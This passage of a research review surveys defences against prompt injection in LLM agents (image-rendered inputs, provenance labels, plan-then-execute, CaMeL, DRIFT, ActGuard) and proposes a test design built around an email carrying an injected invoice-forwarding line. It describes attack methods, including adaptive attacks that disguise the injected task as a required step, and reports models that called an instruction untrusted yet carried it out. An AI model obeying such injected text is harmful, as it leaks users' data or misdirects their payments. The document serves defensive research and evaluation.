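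Pictionary usually reduced the attack success rate, and never increased it on any of ten models. On AgentDojo with fixed attacks, the rate fell from 29% to 8% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 90% to 49% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers also used two automated adaptive attacks and paid experts for 144 hours of manual attacks. Under the strongest of these attacks on AgentDojo, the rate fell from 83% to 31% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

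The effect on performance depended on the task. On customer-service tasks, three models scored within about two percentage points of their results with text. On software repairs, which require copying code exactly, the completion rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini fell by 9–10 percentage points, while Kimi-K2.6's did not fall.

However, the separation is only partial. Once the vision encoder has processed the picture, the language model passes its output and the request through the same layers, and the final input token can attend to both. The protection comes from what the model has learned about images, and harmless training can weaken it. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions presented as images, the models became more likely to follow injected instructions.

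Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, show how much the results vary with the inserted command. They put commands into documents and asked six models questions about the documents. When the documents were turned into images, Qwen3-VL-8B followed commands to add a marker after its answer 5% of the time, down from 74% with text. It still followed commands to replace its answer with a fixed phrase 78% of the time, down from 99%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the opposite with images, adding the marker 47% of the time but almost never replacing its answer.

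Larger type and sharper images made some attacks more successful. Attackers who could try up to eight commands regained most of their lost success on Qwen and Gemini, but not on GPT-5-nano, when the commands asked for markers or a particular answer format. Qwen's score on questions that combined two passages fell to 62% of its score with text.

Poor legibility doesn't explain all the failed attacks, since models could often copy out a command that they hadn't followed. Models also followed the command more often when the user authorised it, even though the image was the same. In those cases, the trusted text affected whether the model acted on a command in an untrusted document, as a strong commitment would require. But the models had still read the command before acting, and different commands or more attempts could change the outcome.

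### Who labels the text

All these methods depend on the text being labelled correctly. This is a limitation, but labelling text is easier than recognising attacks. An email program can track which text it fetched from the inbox, and no wording in an email can change where that text came from. Zverev and colleagues assume this kind of system, where the software always labels outside files as data.

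The labels are harder to assign when one source contains both kinds of text. A user may paste an email into a message without marking where it begins. A web page can contain buttons that belong to the site and comments that anyone could have written. For one browsing benchmark, *Heads of Security* labelled the fixed parts of each page as trusted and everything users could write as untrusted. A company could do the same for its own site, but a general web assistant would have to do it for every site it visits.

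The model's own output is another weak point. The gates treat it as trusted, and the Provenance-Aware Transformer doesn't suppress it. If an assistant copies the invoice line into its notes while reading the email, the copy may lose the untrusted label. An attacker would only need to get the instruction repeated once. Labelling everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted would prevent this, but the gates would also weaken the model's attention to its own reasoning.

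Some documents contain instructions that the assistant should follow. A user might ask it to install a program using the steps in the manual, or to do everything on a shared to-do list. *Heads of Security* accepts that strict separation is unsuitable for such tasks and applies only when the assistant is meant to process outside text as data.

The software could label the manual as trusted for that one request, but then any line an attacker had added to it would be trusted too. A finer policy would have to judge each instruction separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that this means first finding the instructions within the data and then deciding which ones to follow. Labels were supposed to avoid that problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that if the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser to search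 for cases where it fails.

The objection is weaker for a request such as "summarise this email". The assistant doesn't need to obey anything in the email, so the software can label all of it as untrusted without judging individual lines. But labels don't prevent task tampering, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes. An assistant asked to pay a supplier's invoice could correctly treat the whole invoice as data and still pay into an attacker's account.

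## Fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text

The software around a model can keep an assistant on the user's task even if the model's output departs from it. A model only produces text, including its tool calls, and a separate program carries those calls out. If that program accepts only calls that follow from the user's request, an injected line can change what the model writes but not what the assistant does. The arguments that ordinary models can't guarantee a separation between instructions and data don't apply to such a system, because the program decides which calls to run.

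### Writing the plan before opening the email

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the basic design, plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a capable language model, turns the user's request into a list of steps. An executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries them out. The planner finishes before any tool has returned anything, so untrusted text can't affect the list. For the email request, it might write:

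1. Fetch the latest email from the supplier.
2. Summarise its text.
3. Show the summary to the user.

The assistant opens the email in step 1, and the model reads the line about the invoice in step 2. The model may respond with a command to forward the invoice, but the list has no forwarding step, so the software doesn't run the command. The line can still change the wording of the summary. In the earlier notation, the plan depends on t alone, so the system as a whole has a strong commitment to summarising even if the model has none.

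Most agents choose each step only after reading the result of the previous one, so injected text in any of those results could redirect them.

The protection lasts only while the plan stays fixed. Some agents plan again when a step fails, and a planner that reads the failed step's output may be reading the attacker's text. Some executors are also agents that choose their own tools within a step. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an executor only the tools for its current step, so that an agent calculating a total has a calculator but can't send email.

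### Tracking where the email's contents go

A list of steps doesn't control the values that pass between them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, whose address is in an earlier email. The plan must include a sending step, and anyone who can tamper with that email can supply the address that step uses.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls these values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools or give the privileged model instructions. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a set of policies. In the invoice example, a policy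 could block sending the invoice to an address that isn't on the invoice's list of permitted readers.

Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own defences, and none of them recorded a successful attack. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 31% of the user's tasks under attack and 30% without one. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 35% under attack and about 38% without one, compared with 48% and 64% for an undefended agent. Those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may struggle to write a correct program for a whole task in advance, so CaMeL might reduce task completion less with a stronger model.

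The policy checks account for part of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks switched on.

Information can also escape the tags. Suppose a program starts with a flag set to true and changes it to false if the user's bank balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the flag stays unmarked, so the program can send an email that depends on it, which reveals that the balance is high. The attacker doesn't write the program, so this matters only if the privileged model happens to write one like it.

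CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of three gaps in CaMeL's security. If a user pasted the supplier's email into the request, the invoice line would go straight to the privileged model.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list, the planner can't write the steps without reading the list. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this limit and recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security.

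The limit is severe on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. CaMeL completed none of the tasks when Li, Liu and colleagues tested it. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with three different models.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also compared plans for whole tasks with what the agents then did. Without an attack, the plans matched the actual run only 10–16% of the time, depending on the model. Predictions of just the next step's tools matched 59–72% of the time. An agent can often do a task in several ways, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake, but software that enforced the plan would block the alternatives too.

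Li, Liu and colleagues found that fixed and flexible rules gave similar success rates on AgentDojo tasks that needed at most two tool calls. On tasks that needed three or more, success rates fell sharply under fixed rules but stayed stable under flexible ones.

### Checking actions against a looser plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the agent read everything and choose its own actions, then checks each action against a separate plan. An isolated planner, which sees only the user's request, writes this plan as a list of permitted tool calls. The software blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ from the plan, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when the agent writes "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

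Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, using a DeepSeek model told to obey any command in a tool's output. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. It raised false alarms in 1.5% of harmless cases, compared with 27–38% when it blocked every mismatch without consulting a second model. Gong and Deng don't report how many tasks the agent completed, so PlanGuard's effect on task completion is unknown.

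InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers, so its attacks mainly test the ban on unlisted tools. An attack that uses a permitted tool with different arguments would be harder to stop, because the second model would have to judge the arguments and the agent's stated reasoning, both of which the injected text may have shaped. Gong and Deng argue that such an attack would be difficult in practice, but they didn't test one.

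DRIFT, a system by Li, Liu and colleagues, makes a plan from the user's request alone but can change it later. If the agent calls a tool that isn't in the plan, the software allows the call when the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts somebody, a model decides whether the call still fits the user's intention and, if so, adds it to the plan. Before the agent stores each tool result, another model removes any instructions in it that conflict with the request.

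Adding these parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent in AgentDojo showed the benefits and drawbacks of letting the plan change.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

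Allowing changes to the plan recovered about three-quarters of the tasks lost to the fixed plan when there was no attack, but more than doubled the attack success rate. Removing conflicting instructions brought the rate back down. An attacker can try to disguise these instructions so that they aren't recognised and removed, but two kinds of adaptive attack on the removal step raised the success rate only to about 2%.

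The rule that reading is safe is also doubtful. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain the user's data. DRIFT would allow such a request if the software classed fetching a page as reading.

ActGuard, from Wang, Gu and colleagues, has the agent commit only one step ahead. Each time the agent chooses a tool call, it also names one to three tools it might use next. It does this before it sees the result of the call, so untrusted text in that result can't have influenced the prediction.

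An unexpected tool triggers an investigation instead of an immediate block. The software hides one passage of earlier tool output at a time and measures how much the passage favoured the tool that the agent called over the one it had predicted. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the tools' names, the score is:

score = log [P(called) / P(called, passage hidden)] − log [P(predicted) / P(predicted, passage hidden)]

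Suppose hiding the invoice line lowers the probability of forwarding from 0.60 to 0.05 and raises the probability of showing the summary from 0.10 to 0.70. The score is 2.5 + 1.9 = 4.4. The software sends any passage with a positive score to another model, which decides whether the passage is an attack. If it is, the software hides the passage and the agent chooses again. If the agent calls a predicted tool, the software instead looks for the source of the call's arguments in earlier tool outputs.

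Wang and colleagues compared the defences under the same conditions, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| | AgentDojo: completed, no attack | AgentDojo: completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completed, no attack | AgentDyn: completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
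| DRIFT | 62.9% | 57.9% | 1.9% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 59.9% | 0.4% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |

ActGuard doesn't seem to reduce task completion here, but part of its advantage comes from using a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to judge suspicious passages. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the agent completed only 24% of AgentDyn tasks under attack, because ActGuard removed too much harmless text. With a better agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ActGuard reduced task completion on AgentDyn without an attack from 70% to 60%, while the attack success rate fell from 5.4% to 0%.

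He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, train the model itself instead of adding an outside check. Before each tool call, the model has to point out anything in the latest tool result meant to redirect it, and explain how the call follows from the user's request alone. An attacking model supplies the training examples and earns rewards for successful attacks and for finding new methods. The defended model earns rewards for avoiding the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning in the required way.

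They then ran six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases for each model. The average attack success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, the share of tasks completed fell from 57.5% to 55.8% under attack and from 61.9% to 60.8% without an attack. A model trained with a later version of SecAlign completed more tasks under attack (69.2%), but 12.5% of the attacks on it succeeded.

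With this method, the model doesn't commit to anything in advance. It works out what the request requires after reading the injected line, so the line can affect both its reasoning and its tool call. In some of the failures that He and colleagues examined, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. In others, it rejected information from a tool even though it needed that information for the user's task.

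### What a correct plan still lets through

An attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can put a fraudulent message in the report, and the agent will deliver it while following every step correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists manipulated output as another of CaMeL's gaps.

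DRIFT can catch some of this by removing instructions, such as one telling a travel assistant to recommend a particular hotel. But it would not remove a false statement that contains no instruction.

Attackers can also choose the values that go into permitted steps. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, DRIFT can record both cities before the agent reads anything and reject a flight from London to New York. If the user says "pay the bill in the email", the amount and the account number are only in the email. Gong and Deng acknowledge that in this case PlanGuard can check that the agent is making a payment, but has nothing to check those details against.

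When Wang, Gu and colleagues removed ActGuard's check on arguments, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's everyday tasks rose from 3% to 24.5%.

A plan can therefore protect a value only if the request states it or names a source that the attacker doesn't control. CaMeL's tags can enforce a rule that a refund amount must come from the order record, which would stop many task-tampering attacks, but they can't show that the record is correct.

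### Taking tools away at the first untrusted read

A simpler rule is to withdraw tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, this rule stops injections from leaking the user's data. Dongol wrote the proof with help from Claude Code and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

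The result depends on what counts as a leak. Under the strictest standard, noninterference, nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. That would rule out a useful assistant that checks the user's calendar to answer meeting requests. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but uses a model that never obeys untrusted text.

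Two possible secrets, s₁ and s₂, leak if the attacker can send the same text in both cases and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair:

s₁ and s₂ leak in the agent ⇒ s₁ and s₂ leak in the reference agent

An injected line that makes the assistant send the calendar passes this test, because an ordinary meeting request would have made the reference agent send it too. A line that makes the assistant add a password reset code fails, because no email could make the reference agent do that.

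The definition has a loophole. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right. An attacker can then distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so the definition would allow an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once. The result about withdrawing tools avoids this problem because its proof matches every run of the agent with a run of the reference agent in which the attacker sends and sees exactly the same things.

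Suppose an assistant looks up the user's account number, then reads and summarises an email. A line injected into the email tells it to fetch a web page with the account number in the address. Under the rule, opening the email disables the fetching tool, so the call fails and the attacker doesn't get the number. Disabling the tool a step later would give the model time to obey the injected line.

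The theorem holds for every plan and for any text that the model might treat as an instruction, under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the first untrusted read, and a trusted program runs it, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- The software withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and never gives one back.
- Each injection that the model obeys leads to one tool call, not a whole program.
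- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on secret data or on the software's responses.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the software that enforces the rule. That software handles one request at a time, and untrusted text arrives only after it has allowed the read.
- No tool's reply depends on the call, as a reply from a search engine run by the attacker would.
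- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them, but not their timing, refused calls or the agent's internal steps. A summary that loads an image from the attacker's site would break this condition.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would not qualify.
- Starting a new session clears everything that the model retained from untrusted text.
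- If a run could go on forever, the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever.

The theorem also doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak, although a real attacker could learn something from it. It covers only leaks, not false statements in the summary or injections that do damage without disclosing anything.

The email request suits this rule because the assistant needs no further tools after opening the email. If the task ended with a reply to the supplier, the assistant would lose the tool for sending it. Dongol points out that the definition does not count this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too, and that an agent whose every call is blocked would count as secure.

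Asking the user to approve the reply would let the assistant keep the sending tool. Approval of the exact message and recipient prevents anything else from being sent, although an attacker who can see the timing may still learn something from it. If the user approves only the use of the tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval first and send something else.

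## Testing whether the trusted task survives adversarial text

When software enforces a plan, an assistant's good behaviour reveals little about the model. Researchers testing the model's own commitment have to let it choose its actions freely and record what it does. The design below does this for the email example by combining existing methods.

### Building the prompts

The trusted request is always "Summarise this email", and the researcher varies the rest of the prompt. The assistant has a tool for forwarding mail, connected to a dummy server so that no mail leaves the test.

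| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Email | Clean; with a harmless instruction; with an injected instruction |
| Order | Request before the email; request after it |
| Role label on the email | Tool; user |
| Type of injected instruction | Replaces the summary; adds a forwarding step; alters the summary |

The request and the email are always in separate messages, because WhoWins showed that a message boundary can reverse which of two lines a model follows. The email may come first if the assistant opened it earlier in the session. Early commitment can't explain any resistance in that order, so it serves as a comparison. If the model resists the adversarial text better when the request comes first, early commitment is one possible reason.

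The harmless instruction is a line such as "please return the signed form by Friday", which the supplier intends for the user. The assistant should treat it as part of the email. If a probe reacts to this line as strongly as to an injected one, it may only be detecting sentences phrased as instructions.

In another control, the user authorises the injected instruction. The email contains the same line about the invoice, but the user has also asked the assistant to forward any invoice the supplier mentions, so the assistant should forward it. If it doesn't, the main test may show only that the assistant can't operate the tool or never forwards invoices.

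### Reading and swapping the task

The researcher records activations at the last token of the request, the last token of the email and the final input token. For each position, the researcher trains a separate probe on clean emails only to distinguish requests to summarise from requests to translate. The researcher then applies the probes to emails with an injected line.

When the request comes first, the causal mask prevents the email from affecting the first of these readings, so any difference between emails larger than rounding error must come from a software bug. The other two readings test whether the task stays readable. To test whether the model can also use it, the researcher copies each activation into a prompt that has an email but no request, and checks whether the model summarises the email.

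The swap needs a second request, "Translate this email", adjusted to the same number of tokens as the first so that the email keeps its position. The researcher runs the model on the same email after each request, stores the keys and values, and then combines them in four ways.

| Keys and values for the request | Keys and values for the email | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Summarise | Ordinary behaviour when asked to summarise |
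| Translate | Summarise | The direct influence of the request's tokens |
| Summarise | Translate | The influence of task information stored at the email's tokens |
| Translate | Translate | Ordinary behaviour when asked to translate |

In every run, the model recomputes the tokens after the email, including the final input token. Most existing patching experiments changed only that token, so they couldn't separate these influences.

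Suppose that, with a clean email, replacing only the request's keys and values makes the model translate. The researcher then repeats the swap with the invoice line in the email. If the model still translates, the request's tokens still determine the task. If it forwards the invoice in all four combinations, the injected line determines the task. If it translates only when the email's keys and values come from the translation run, it is relying on task information at the email's tokens.

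Mixing keys and values from two runs creates a state that never occurs in normal use, and this alone could change the model's behaviour. As a control, the researcher swaps in keys and values from a reworded request to summarise, which should leave the task the same.

We would have evidence of a strong commitment if changing the request changed the task even with the invoice line present, but changing the email did not.

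### Scoring four outcomes

The researcher records separately whether the assistant performed the trusted task and whether it performed the injected one. The outcome can be the trusted task only, the injected task only, both, or neither. A complete refusal counts as neither. If the assistant writes the summary but follows an injected line and presents the attacker's bank details as the supplier's, the outcome counts as both.

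The attack success rate combines the second and third outcomes and treats the other two as equally good. The table shows two hypothetical models with the same rate.

| Outcome in 100 attacked runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted task only | 90 | 25 |
| Both tasks | 0 | 10 |
| Injected task only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither task | 0 | 65 |

Both models have an attack success rate of 10%. But Model A nearly always does what the user asked, while Model B usually does nothing.

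Clean emails provide the baseline. If Model B also does neither task in 65 of 100 runs without an attack, it is simply bad at summarising email.

### What a resisted attack can hide

Even a result of "trusted task only" can hide the loss of text that the user needed. Hermon and colleagues designed the SecFid benchmark to reveal such losses. In one example, the user asks for all the universities named in a document. The document names two, and somebody has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?"

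A model that obeys the inserted question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the original two. If the inserted line had instead told the model to reply with a single word, the list would have been the same whether the model treated the line as data or ignored it.

SecFid has 1,168 such cases, in which models translate or edit text, or extract or count names. Its security score is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted question, and its fidelity score is the share in which the model did not ignore it. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% for fidelity but 47.8% for security. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.7% for fidelity and 85.2% for security.

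The table shows how four defences changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. A model can both obey the question and keep it as data, so the "obeyed" column overlaps with the others.

| Defence | Obeyed | Kept as data | Ignored | Neither kept nor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% | 42.1% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% | 6.9% |
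| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 8.6% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% | 35.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore the inserted text about twice as often. Hermon and colleagues also found a difference among the cases in which the undefended model had obeyed the inserted text. With SecAlign, the model treated the inserted question as data in 54% of these cases and ignored it in 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with DefensiveTokens.

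The fidelity score counts only ignored text as a failure, so a model that refused every request would score 100% for both security and fidelity. ASIDE scored 75.3% for fidelity, even though at least 30% of its outputs neither obeyed the question nor matched either expected answer. This is another reason to record "neither task" as a separate outcome.

The loss also occurs in agents. In 252 tool-use cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity scores were only 53%, 73% and 67%.

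Further training can prevent some of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer keeping the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training excluded, the share of questions the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it obeyed fewer than 1%.

In the email test, the translation request can be used to measure fidelity as well as for the swap, because a correct translation must include the invoice line, while a correct summary may omit it. The test should also vary where the line appears in the email. When Hermon and colleagues moved the inserted question from the start of a document to the middle, models obeyed it 33 percentage points less often in editing tasks. In translation tasks, models obeyed it more often when it was at the end than at the start.

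How much fidelity is worth depends on what each mistake costs. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious line or drop it. Dropping the line has the lower expected cost when:

chance that the line is an attack > cost of losing text / (cost of losing text + cost of a successful attack)

If wrongly forwarding an invoice is 99 times as bad as losing a sentence, the system should drop any line with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This calculation leaves out the best option, which is to keep the line without obeying it.

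### Measuring when a model commits

Two studies from 2026 measure when a model settles on an answer or an action, though neither includes an attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B short problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before its verdict. At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed the probability that the model would continue with each answer, using a fixed set of wordings:

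δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

δ is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no" and negative when "no" is more likely. When δ is 2 or −2, the more likely answer has about 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The commitment time is the earliest token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of the model's final answer and after which δ never changes sign.

In the main tests, the verdict appeared on average 37 to 54 tokens into the response, and the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before that. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, right or wrong. In one set of problems, the model committed early to eight wrong answers.

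For the email test, the two answers could be two tool calls, one that delivers a summary and one that forwards the invoice:

δ = log P(deliver summary) − log P(forward invoice)

But Zhang and colleagues measured a model while it wrote, whereas an assistant has to read the email first. While reading, the model predicts the email's next word, so the probability of a tool call at that point means little. The researcher would have to cut the email off at several points, close the message each time, and compute δ where the assistant would begin its reply, to show what it would do if the email ended there.

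The definition of commitment time carries over less well. It requires that the preference not change later, so it can only be applied after the run is over. Suppose δ is 5 right after the request. It might stay there if the email is clean, which would count as a commitment made before the email, but fall to −1 if the invoice line is added. Since the early value is the same in both runs, it can't be used to tell whether the preference will survive. A single δ also misses an assistant that delivers the summary and then forwards the invoice, so the researcher would need to measure again after the first tool call.

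In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an apparent commitment could be overturned. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, reasoning in writing before each move. They interrupted the reasoning at many points, made the model choose one of the four directions, and recorded its preference. They defined commitment as the earliest of these points after which the preferred direction stayed the same.

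Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a choice at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after its preference had changed six times on average. When the model also stated its choice in its reasoning, the measured preference nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

The researchers then added one sentence to the unfinished reasoning, saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the sentence always switched its preference to the suggested move. Even when that probability was at least 95%, the sentence switched the preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases overall. So a preference that the model would have kept to the end of an undisturbed run can still be easy to overturn.

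An injected line in an email may influence the model less than this sentence, because the sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, which the model has good reason to trust. But the same method would work for the email. The researcher could measure the model's preference for the trusted task just before the injected line and again at the end, to see how strong the initial preference must be to survive.

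Changing activations had much less effect than changing text. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a chosen move by adding a direction to the activations over the last 12 reasoning tokens. This produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction. Fully replacing the activations with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering could shift δ slightly but didn't reliably change the answer. So if the swap in the email test has no effect, the researcher should check whether a swap of the same size can change the task when the email is clean.

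### Letting the attacker adapt

Most benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, usually written before the defence existed, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers proposed an attack, observed how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. Most of the defences failed against these attacks more than 90% of the time.

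Two defences tested on AgentDojo make the user's task more prominent, one by sandwiching and the other by marking the trusted text. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The adaptive attack also raised the success rate against a later version of SecAlign from 2% to 96%. *Heads of Security* found a similar gap with an undefended GPT-OSS-20B.

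One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task. A model may carry out that step because it is committed to finishing the user's task. In the email test, this would count as "both tasks".

Another defence in the study, MELON, resembles the swap. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The adaptive attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The informed attacker wrote text that triggered the harmful call only when the agent had the user's real request.

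The same trick could mislead a researcher who uses the swap. An injected line might tell the assistant to forward the invoice only if the user has asked for a summary. Forwarding would then depend on the tokens in the user's request, just as a trusted task would. The researcher has to record which task the model performs after the swap, not just whether its behaviour changes.

In the email test, the attacker should know the design, see the outcome of every attempt and be free to rewrite the email. The attacker should also try each type of injection separately, since an attack that fails to replace the summary may still add to it. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models researchers use to judge outputs can be fooled, so the record of tool calls is a safer way to tell whether the assistant forwarded anything.

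They also recommend testing with human attackers. The more than 500 people in their competition collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for the automated search. Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a system it trained to find attacks, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

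### Current rates by number of attempts

Some developers now report how often attacks succeed as the attacker gets more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the card for Opus 5, from July 2026.

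| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 writing code, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
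| Opus 4.8, general test from Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, same test as Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2.0% |

The same model can withstand every attack in one setting and usually fail in another. The tests also differ, so the table doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. The last two rows do, however, show an improvement over Opus 4.8.

In another test, attackers failed to hijack Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that browser-agent attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Because safeguards can stop attacks that would have worked on the model alone, researchers should turn them off when testing the model's commitment to its task, although a company testing its product should leave them on.

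OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one figure for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against attacks OpenAI already knew about. If Nasr and colleagues are right, such a score is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those made through tools and outside content. The email test needs to deliver its attacks through tools and outside content.

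### What a number of trials can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so a researcher who sees no successes can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. With n trials and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

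For the 129 browser scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%. To show that a rate is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 trials without a success.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant, running on Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it break its security rules. The formula gives a limit of 0.05%, but only if future attackers are no better than those who took part. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

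Repeated attempts also matter. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Real attack attempts are usually not independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed in the easier ones.

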